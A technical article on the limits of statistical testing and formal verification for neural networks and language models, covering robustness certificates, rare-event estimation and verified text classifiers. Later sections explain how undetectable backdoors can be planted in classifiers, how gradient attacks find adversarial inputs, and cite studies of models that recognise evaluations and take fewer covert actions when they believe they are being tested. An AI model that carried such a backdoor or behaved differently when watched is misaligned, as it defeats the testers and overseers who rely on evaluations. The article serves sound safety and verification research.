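These sample sizes are far too small to show that software meets the standard for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

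Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

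Faster computers solve only part of this problem. To meet the requirement, a controller that handles ten inputs per second may fail on at most 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵. Under the zero-failure bound, showing this with 99% confidence takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure. A data centre that ran a billion inputs per second could finish in 19 days, but someone would have to collect that many independent inputs from real operation and decide whether each output was correct. Butler and Finelli noted that checking the answers often makes a test take longer than running the program.

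Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough either, because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If this trend continued, it would take 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They also found diminishing returns in real test data. While the total testing time of a command and control system grew almost twelvefold, its average time to failure grew less than fourfold.

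### Can earlier evidence replace some of the tests?

A common reply is that engineers never start from complete ignorance. They may have proofs, careful reviews or experience with similar systems, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with test results. Suppose that before testing, they believe with probability q that the software has no faults at all. To be cautious, they assume that if it does have faults, its failure rate is only just above the limit ε, where faults are hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate exceeds ε is

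(1 − q)(1 − ε)ⁿ / (q + (1 − q)(1 − ε)ⁿ).

To bring this down to 1% for a limit of one in a million, they need the following number of clean tests:

| Belief before testing that there are no faults | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 million |
| 90% | 2.4 million |
| 95% | 1.7 million |
| 99% | none |

An initial belief of 50% hardly reduces the testing needed compared with the calculation without prior evidence. At 99%, the tests add nothing because the engineers already believed what they wanted to show. The method reduces testing only to the extent that people accept the initial belief, and a wrong belief makes the conclusion wrong too.

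For a short program with a formal proof, a high value of q, the probability that the software never fails, may be justified. For a pedestrian detector, q is close to zero, because nobody can reasonably believe that it never makes a mistake. Engineers could argue instead that earlier detectors of the same design had low failure rates, and count that experience as, say, two million tests without a failure. The new network would then need 2.6 million more to reach 4.6 million. But this assumes that the new network resembles the old ones in the rare situations where failures occur. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that can be demonstrated, though not enough for the most critical systems.

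### The conditions behind every guarantee

The samples have to be independent. A car that records ten images per second collects 100,000 images in less than three hours, but neighbouring images are almost identical. If 100,000 images without a failure come from only 50 drives, and the images within each drive are nearly interchangeable, they provide about as much evidence as 50 independent samples. The zero-failure limit is then 6% instead of 0.003%.

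The sampled inputs must also come from the distribution the network will meet in use. The failure rate of Property B is 0.01% only if inputs are spread evenly over the square. If one input in ten were (1, 0), the rate would be at least 10%. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another. Sampling small changes around a single image gives a guarantee about those changes only. An attacker who chooses the inputs does not follow the distribution the engineers sampled. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends that security certificates state the conditions under which their statistical guarantees hold.

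Testing on a sample requires a reliable way to recognise failures. For properties A and B, comparing the output with a number is enough. For images, people usually decide, and they make mistakes. If they notice only half of the failures, the zero-failure limit doubles. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. If people wrongly report a failure once in a thousand cases, 4.6 million images would produce about 4,600 false alarms, and engineers would have to check each one before concluding that the test found no failures.

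Finally, the network must stay the same. Repairing an ordinary program usually changes a few lines, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that even this can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can be confident in the repaired program. Retraining a network can change every weight and therefore any answer. Engineers can test the new version on the old inputs if those inputs did not influence the retraining and the analysis accounts for the repeated attempts. If they add the failed inputs to the training data, as is common when repairing a network, they need a fresh sample.

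## Can sampling show that small changes to an input are harmless?

Engineers can test a network's robustness by making many copies of an image, each with a small random change, and checking whether the network's decision stays the same. Nobody has to label the copies. Because a random-number generator makes the changes, the samples are independent and their distribution is known. However, an attacker won't choose changes at random.

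### Properties that compare two runs

A single output above 0.99 disproves Property B. Global robustness requires the network to make the same decision on any two inputs that are close together, so disproving it takes a pair of outputs. Computer scientists call a requirement on several runs taken together a hyperproperty. Böhme and colleagues describe an example from computer security, noninterference, which requires that nothing the public can observe about a program depend on secret data. Exposing a leak requires comparing runs with different secrets.

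Local robustness also compares two decisions, but one input is fixed. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore classes it as an ordinary property. Once engineers know the decision on the original image, any altered image that gets a different decision is a counterexample. For global robustness, both inputs vary. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) lets existing network verifiers check such properties by adding small hand-built networks that generate the inputs and compare the outputs.

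A network usually cannot achieve perfect global robustness. Suppose the example network decides "apart" if y is above 0.5 and "close" otherwise. The inputs (0.76, 0.25) and (0.74, 0.25) are almost identical but fall on different sides of the limit. Any useful definition of robustness has to allow for such borderline cases.

### All nearby inputs or nearly all?

At (0.8, 0.2), the network outputs 0.6 and decides "apart". If each input may change by up to 0.051, the output can fall to 0.498, which changes the decision, so the network is not robust there. But the decision changes only in one corner of the small square of permitted inputs, about one part in 5,200 of its area, so it is still true that at most 0.1% of nearby inputs change the decision.

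Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call this share the adversarial density. Their tool PROVERO tests whether it is below a chosen threshold. If the density is at or below the threshold, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ, and if the density exceeds the threshold by more than a chosen margin, it returns "no" with the same probability. For a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, the standard calculation for estimating the density directly needs more than 55 million samples. PROVERO instead uses a series of statistical tests that can often stop much earlier.

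Baluta and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an attacker needs only one bad input, however rare such inputs are. They reply that the distance to the nearest bad input is very hard to compute for large networks, and that in their experiments the density of bad inputs was a good indicator of how large a change known attacks needed.

### Why random changes miss what an attacker finds

The objection gets stronger as the number of input values grows. A classifier might add up 150,528 colour values, as many as VGG16 receives, and change its decision if the total falls by a tenth of the most that the permitted changes could achieve. An attacker can cause that fall by darkening every value by a tenth of the permitted amount. Random changes go up about as often as down and mostly cancel out, so the chance that they produce a large enough fall is below 10⁻³²⁶ by Hoeffding's inequality. A guarantee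 that at most one nearby image in a million changes the decision would be correct, but the attack would still work.

Attackers find such changes with the gradient, which measures how a small change to each input affects the output. In the two-input example, the gradient shows that lowering x1 and raising x2 reduces y, so following it leads to the bad corner. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the most damaging direction. After each step, it moves any value outside the permitted range back into it.

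### Fitting a simple model around one input

PROVERO records only whether each sample changes the decision. DeepPAC, a tool that Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, introduced, also uses the scores behind the decision:

1. It runs the network on random inputs within the permitted range.
2. For each wrong label, it subtracts the correct label's score from the wrong label's score. The result is negative as long as the correct label wins.
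3. It fits a linear surrogate to these differences, making its largest error on the samples, λ, as small as possible.
4. It calculates the surrogate's maximum over the whole range by moving each input in the direction that raises the difference. If the maximum plus λ is below zero for every wrong label, DeepPAC reports that the network is robust.

The third step relies on scenario optimisation, a method from control engineering for fitting a solution to a random sample of conditions when there are infinitely many. If the surrogate has v adjustable numbers, including λ, then

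K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + v)

samples are enough. With confidence 1 − δ, the surrogate's error then exceeds λ on at most a share ε of the permitted inputs.

In the two-input example, v is 4, counting a constant, two coefficients and λ. For ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, DeepPAC needs 2,182 samples. About two times in three, none would fall in the bad corner. But the network is linear in this region, so the surrogate would be exact, and its maximum would still reveal the corner.

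Images need far more samples. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and ten labels, v is 7,066, and the same guarantee takes about 1.4 million samples. Even with ε = 0.4, the calculation ran out of memory. DeepPAC therefore first makes a rough fit, then refines only the largest coefficients. Once the coefficients are fixed, only λ is left to determine, and 1,582 fresh samples are enough.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested 20 networks with 45,000 to 58 million parameters. On 12 networks that classify digits, they compared DeepPAC and PROVERO with ERAN, then a leading formal verifier, and with the attack PGD. ERAN found a size of change that was certainly safe, and PGD found one at which its attack succeeded. DeepPAC's estimates mostly fell between the two. PROVERO usually certified changes of more than 100 on a scale of 255, well beyond the point where PGD had found bad inputs. These answers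 could still be correct, because PROVERO allowed 1% of nearby inputs to fail.

The comparison reflects the tools of 2021, and verifiers have improved a great deal since. ERAN could hardly prove robustness to changes of 4 or more on three classifiers of small colour photographs. Sampling had a clearer advantage on large networks. DeepPAC analysed two networks with about 26 million parameters, using 121,600 samples per image. With ten possible labels, it reported robustness to changes of up to 4 for 30 of 50 images on one network and 29 on the other. PGD found a misclassification for only one image on each network, so about 20 images per network remained unresolved.

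DeepPAC also works on networks that engineers can query but not inspect. Li, Sun and colleagues tested an image-recognition service from the Chinese company Baidu on a photograph of a dandelion. They could not establish robustness, but they used the surrogate to find an altered photograph that the service labelled "sky".

A positive result from DeepPAC doesn't rule out an attack, because the surrogate may be wrong on a share ε of the inputs. Allowing ten times as many errors shifted the estimate of how much an input can safely change by at most one step out of 255. The results therefore seem to depend mainly on the assumption that networks are nearly linear around an input. Someone who deliberately hides a narrow failure in a network breaks this assumption, and the samples and surrogate probably wouldn't reveal the failure.

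### Predicting a range of outputs

Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV, one of the tools in the verification competition, uses conformal prediction to analyse networks too large for its exact methods. Conformal prediction derives a range for future outputs from a sample of past ones and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes the basic procedure. Engineers use one set of random inputs to choose a centre and a scale for each output. They then run the network on a second set and calculate how far each result lies from the centre. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and choose one near the top as the limit. If there are 999 distances and the limit is the 990th, the result for a new input drawn in the same way has at least a 99% chance of falling within the limit. This percentage is an average over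 all the samples the engineers might have drawn.

For changes of up to 0.051 around (0.8, 0.2), the range is typically about 0.508 to 0.692. The whole range lies above 0.5, so the method would report "apart" with 99% probability even though the bad corner exists.

*NNV3* (2026) integrates the probabilistic mode more closely with the rest of the tool, so any feature built for the sound mode also works in the probabilistic one. Engineers still need to keep track of which mode produced a result, because only the sound mode covers every input.

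### Robustness across many inputs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, extended sampling from one input to a whole task. They generated realistic handwritten characters with a program and tested a network that recognises them. For each character, they estimated the share of slight alterations that changed the network's decision. They then calculated how many characters had a share below a given threshold.

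The shares were often too small to measure by ordinary sampling, so the study used multilevel splitting. This method starts with 200 altered versions of a character and keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the decision. It then makes random variations of these, accepting only those that are at least as close, until there are 200 again. Each round reaches cases about ten times rarer, so 15 rounds can reach an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

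Running this on every character would take too long. For the others, they used the average and spread of the score differences in 200 samples and assumed that the differences follow a normal distribution. For example, if the average lies eight standard deviations on the safe side, the estimated failing share is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. They corrected these estimates using the characters on which they had run the full method. With 800 characters, the results were:

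| Share of altered versions that may change the decision | Characters within this limit |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

About a quarter of the characters therefore had an estimated failing share above 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary sampling, which used 100,000 altered versions of each of 25 characters, could not measure the two smaller limits.

These figures come from one network and one kind of image, and they depend on how realistic the generated characters are. The guarantee is also weaker than "certifying" suggests, because sampling theory limits the error from testing only some of the characters but not the error from assuming a normal distribution. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that a network can have failures that random testing would practically never find.

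### Changing the classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used sampling to obtain a guarantee against every change within a certain distance. The guarantee applies to a new classifier built from the network. This classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and chooses the most common label.

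A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. If a large majority of the copies have the same label, a slight shift can't overturn that majority, wherever the network's mistakes are. Suppose the most common label has probability p₁, the runner-up has probability p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The decision then stays the same for every change shorter than

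R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The length of a change is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual input values.

For the input (0.8, 0.2) and σ = 0.1, about 76% of noisy copies give "apart" and 24% give "close". The values of Φ⁻¹ are 0.707 and −0.707, so R is 0.071. The bad corner is 0.072 away, just outside the radius. The formula is almost exact here because the boundary between the two decisions is a straight line, which is the worst case the formula has to cover. Cohen and colleagues proved that the two probabilities alone can never justify a larger radius.

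The probabilities have to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its probability. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 10,000 certificates the expected number of errors is at most ten. The number of samples also limits the radius R. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, R can't exceed about 3.8σ, and certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

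Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct with a certificate | Correct without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 allows one colour value to change by 255, or 1,000 values to change by 8 each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by less than 1.

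The protection makes the classifier slower. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Ordinary use needs fewer noisy copies, but the classifier then abstains when the vote is too close, as it did on 12% of photographs with 100 copies. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain more often by pushing an input close to the edge of the certified radius.

Later versions try to reduce the accuracy lost to noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes one approach, which cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) before passing it to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the standard version of this approach certifies considerably fewer images at radii below 1.0 than methods without a denoiser,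 although those methods lose accuracy faster as the radius grows. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that voting over several cleaned copies raised certified accuracy on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

The highest recent figures need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures a change to an input by adding up the sizes of the changes to its individual values. On CIFAR-10, it reports 86.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison, from 2020, fell from 69.8% to 29.2%. These radii permit fewer changes than the same Euclidean radii, so the figures aren't comparable with Cohen and colleagues' results. The new method also calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network instead of measuring it by sampling. As with any surrogate,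 the certificate applies to the network itself only if someone bounds the approximation's error.

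## Do statistical guarantees survive an attacker or a change of inputs?

A thousand samples from the square, none of which violate Property B, certify that the example network violates it on fewer than 0.3% of inputs. This is correct, since the true rate is 0.01%. But an attacker can violate the property every time by submitting (1, 0), for which the network outputs 1.

The certificate covers reliability, the chance of failure when inputs come from a known distribution. Security concerns inputs chosen to cause a failure, so it depends on whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find. A low failure rate slows down an attacker who can only guess, but even at 0.01%, random guessing takes 10,000 attempts on average, which a program can make in seconds. An attacker who knows the weights can follow the gradient to a failing input.

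### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even many varied tests can miss a weakness an attacker could use. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company builds in a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by slightly changing a detail such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

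"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. No efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially, can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. There are two main theorems:

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector can use | the network's answers to any inputs | the answers, all the weights and the training data |
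| Networks covered | any classifier | certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard |
| Can someone who has seen the backdoor in use copy it? | no | yes |

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the network, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. The checker overrides the network's decision only if the signature is valid. Signatures require only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If one random application in 2¹²⁸ contained a valid signature, a bank that tested a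 billion applications per second would need about 10²² years to find one.

An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, but the white-box construction hides the backdoor even from that inspector. The honest training procedure fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the output weights. The company follows the same steps on the bank's own data, except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers consider too hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for ReLU networks relies on a different hard problem, finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

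All the sampling methods described so far run the network on inputs that someone can generate efficiently. On a network with such a backdoor, they would almost certainly give the same results as on a clean one. Their certificates would also be correct, because the altered applications are vanishingly rare among ordinary ones.

### How widely do the theorems apply?

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box theorem covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks but relies on a still impractical cryptographic technique for scrambling programs.

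*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose other layers meet certain restrictions. The backdoor lets the trainer make two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The inspector could find such a pair of inputs, but honestly trained networks have such pairs too, so finding one would not prove tampering.

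Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the 2022 lattice construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes that work even better than the backdoor. The theorem guarantees that the backdoor stays hidden, but not that it gives the company a power nobody else has.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only tamper with the labels of training examples cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection. If training on labelled examples can teach the network which inputs trigger the backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise those inputs too. Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger,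 which may be the hardest part.

### What can proofs over the weights still do?

A proof covers every input in a region, including any that contain a backdoor trigger. If a sound verifier proves that changing the last digits of the amount never changes the bank's decision, no backdoor can work through those digits unless it exploits rounding.

The white-box theorem limits how often a fast verifier can produce such proofs. Suppose honest training produces perfectly robust networks, but a company can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored networks, because they are not robust. If it could quickly certify the honest ones, its results would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify the honest networks too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock"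 to certifying robustness.

The argument applies only to verifiers with limited time, and does not show that networks from ordinary training are hard to verify. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines sampling with abstract interpretation to check small digit classifiers for triggers of limited size. The method verified most of the clean networks and generated triggers for networks with non-cryptographic backdoors.

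### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove the effects of backdoors without detecting them. It starts with a program that should add two numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never gives the program the original pair x and y, so it doesn't matter if the program is wrong on that pair.

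They adapt this to networks whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the inputs. For each input, the method picks two random points on a straight line with it, runs the network on both, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the output at the original input. It repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, so an attacker cannot steer the method toward a trigger.

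The method needs no assumption about who trained the network, but it needs a strong assumption about the task's structure. Versions exist for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees, but pedestrian detection has no known structure of this kind. The method also magnifies errors. With 100 inputs, an answer accurate to within 0.1 requires a network that is accurate to within 0.00005 on nearly all inputs.

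Randomized smoothing is less demanding, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can neutralise a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the changes the backdoor uses. A company that expects this defence can use larger changes, or make the network give the wrong answer on all inputs near a chosen one. In the second case, the smoothing certificate would correctly show that the decision is stable around that input, but the decision would be the wrong one the attacker chose.

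Further training may not help either, because anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. The bank could instead demand cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, but it would also have to make sure that the random numbers used in training were genuine.

### How much does a guarantee weaken when the inputs change?

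Inputs can also change without an attacker. A camera ages, or a company sells its product in a country with different weather. If engineers know how much the new distribution differs from the one they sampled, they can adjust the guarantee.

One measure is the total variation distance τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The failing inputs are one such set, so if the failure rate on the sampled distribution is at most ε, then

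failure rate in use ≤ ε + τ.

Suppose a faulty sensor sends (1, 0) to the example network 2% of the time, and the other inputs still come evenly from the square. The distance between the old and new input distributions is 0.02, so the limit for Property B rises from 0.3% to 2.3%. The true rate rises from 0.01% to about 2.01%, so the limit is not much higher than it needs to be here.

A different bound works better when every kind of input still occurs but some have become more common. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as in the sample, each failing input contributes at most r times as much to the failure rate, so

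failure rate in use ≤ r × ε.

With r = 5, a limit of one in a million becomes five in a million. If we know only that the distance is 0.01, the same limit becomes about 1%, and the millions of tests behind it are almost useless.

For an attacker who always submits (1, 0), the distance is 1 and r has no upper limit, so neither bound says anything.

Both bounds require the total distance between the distributions of test images and images from the road, which engineers rarely know. They can compare how often it rains in each, but a difference in one feature only shows that the total distance is at least that large. Even if weather, lighting and traffic all match, the distance may still be large because the images may differ in something nobody measured.

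### Estimating failures too rare for a test set

Even if the distribution of inputs stays the same, a limit of one failure in a million allows a thousand failures in a billion requests. Testing enough inputs to certify a much lower rate may be impractical. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore tried to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

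The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next one. The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion), and the experiments used tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the event entirely.

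Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the difference. For Property B, we could sample only from two small squares with sides of 0.02, one in each failing corner. They cover 0.08% of the possible inputs, and one point in eight inside them fails. Multiplying 1/8 by 0.08% gives the correct rate of 0.01%, and a few hundred samples are enough for a good estimate. But if the network also failed outside the squares, the estimate would miss those failures.

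The other approach works without finding a failing input. It records the numbers inside the model just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n records into n² artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton explain why such methods could still matter. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling would have the same problem with a signature backdoor, because it would find no trigger and give an estimate of zero.

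Even without a backdoor, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The 2024 experiments adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that the independence assumption leads mainly to overestimates. Their own method, multilevel splitting on the model's internal numbers, had less bias on two of the three models, but it assumes a particular distribution for those numbers. A tester who mainly fears underestimates may still prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

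### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a question it has always refused may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. But if each of 100,000 questions has an elicitation probability of 0.00002, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

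Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a large set of questions from a much smaller set:

1. It measures the elicitation probability p of each test question.
2. It converts p into the score −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier questions.
3. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that reach it.
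4. It extends the line to rarer questions.

Suppose p is at least 0.000045 for the riskiest 1% of questions and at least 0.0067 for the riskiest 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 10 to 5. If it halves again each time the questions become ten times rarer, p is about 0.08 for the riskiest question in 10,000 and about 0.29 for the riskiest in 100,000.

The forecasting tests covered 19 chemical and biological substances and mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts for 90,000 questions, made from tests of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method is therefore useful as a warning but does not provide a guarantee.

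The extrapolation assumes that the ten riskiest test questions already follow the pattern of the extreme cases, and that later questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their questions to the model. A backdoor would break the first assumption, because its trigger can work every time while no other question reveals the backdoor.

### Models that can tell tests from use

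With language models, tests may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which nine leading models scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using each model's internal activations also separated test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 for every model.

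Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of real requests but never to a request that it recognises as a test, and it fails to recognise one test in a thousand. In a million tests, it would fail to recognise about 1,000 and give harmful answers to about ten of those. Testers would then estimate a rate of 0.001%, 1,000 times too low. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The ratio bound gives the right answer, because requests that don't look like tests are 1,000 times as common in use as in the sample, but testers would have to know that number.

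The evidence that real models behave this way is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers suppressed such reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which the gap in compliance between the two settings exceeded 1% for only five of 25 models. It also cites a 2026 study in which Knecht and colleagues found that mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. Models' ability to recognise tests is therefore better established than its effect on their behaviour, but a tester can't assume the effect is zero for a new model.

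Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some chance of appearing, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. This would avoid relying on tests that look real, but their methods have so far worked only on single tokens from small models.

### Testing on real traffic

Engineers can also test by replaying a random sample of logged requests from real use. These requests contain no artificial clues, and the usual bounds apply to the period the logs cover. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses records of the institute's work with the programming tool Claude Code to check how realistic its tests are.

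Developers can also compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during ordinary use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rates for the language model Beam were similar, except on tests that try to bypass its safety training. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so this comparison can reveal unrealistic tests but cannot prove that tests are realistic.

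According to the institute's case study, many of the most serious risks arise in tasks for which nobody yet uses these models, so there are no logged requests to replay. If a model acts as an agent, replaying a request also means rebuilding the files and websites it used, and any difference may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Logs can also become outdated, because users change their requests when a new model can do more and attackers adapt when a defence blocks them.

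Monitoring after release helps with such changes because it samples current traffic. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using it to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk, so that developers could act before the first harmful answer. If a failure gives no such warning, monitoring detects it only after it has occurred, and only if someone recognises it.

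Monitoring may also catch a backdoor in use. In the 2022 lattice construction, the company adds the same secret numbers to every input. If the bank obtained both the original and changed versions of an application, it could subtract one from the other to recover the secret numbers. With the signature construction, intercepting even many changed applications would not help the bank predict the next one.

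## What can be verified about large language models and the software around them?

Monitoring detects a harmful answer only after a model has given it, whereas a proof could rule it out in advance. In language processing, researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for small text classifiers and for transformers with a few thousand weights. For full-size models, engineers can test the model on sampled prompts, or leave it unverified and prove properties of the ordinary program around it.

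### What a proof about a text classifier covers

European law requires chatbots to say they are not human when a user asks. A chatbot therefore has to recognise that question however it is phrased or misspelt. The safeNLP benchmark contains one small classifier for this task and another that recognises medical questions.

The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and each proof covers a box around the variants of one sentence. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verified classifier has only 128 hidden ReLUs. The proofs do not show where Sentence-BERT will place a given sentence.

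In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this problem the embedding gap. A box may contain hardly any sentences that users would type, and it may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. For example, Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. One rephrasing asked only whether the chatbot enjoys conversation. If a verified box contains a sentence like that, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong.

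They measured both effects on networks trained to be robust inside the boxes. With their best settings, they obtained these results:

| | Questions about being human | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes verified | 21.9% | 73.5% |
| Sentence variants inside a verified box | 21.7% | 70.6% |
| Verified boxes that also contain a sentence of the wrong kind | 3 of 3,400 boxes | 0 of 989 boxes |

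The boxes rarely contained sentences of the wrong kind. One that they did contain was "You a chump", a variant of a question that has nothing to do with being human. Low coverage is the bigger problem, since almost four-fifths of the variants of the disclosure question lay outside every verified box. The medical figure may also be optimistic because, judging by the counts, the variants seem to have come from the same 989 sentences as the boxes. A new phrasing from a real user is probably less likely to fall inside a box.

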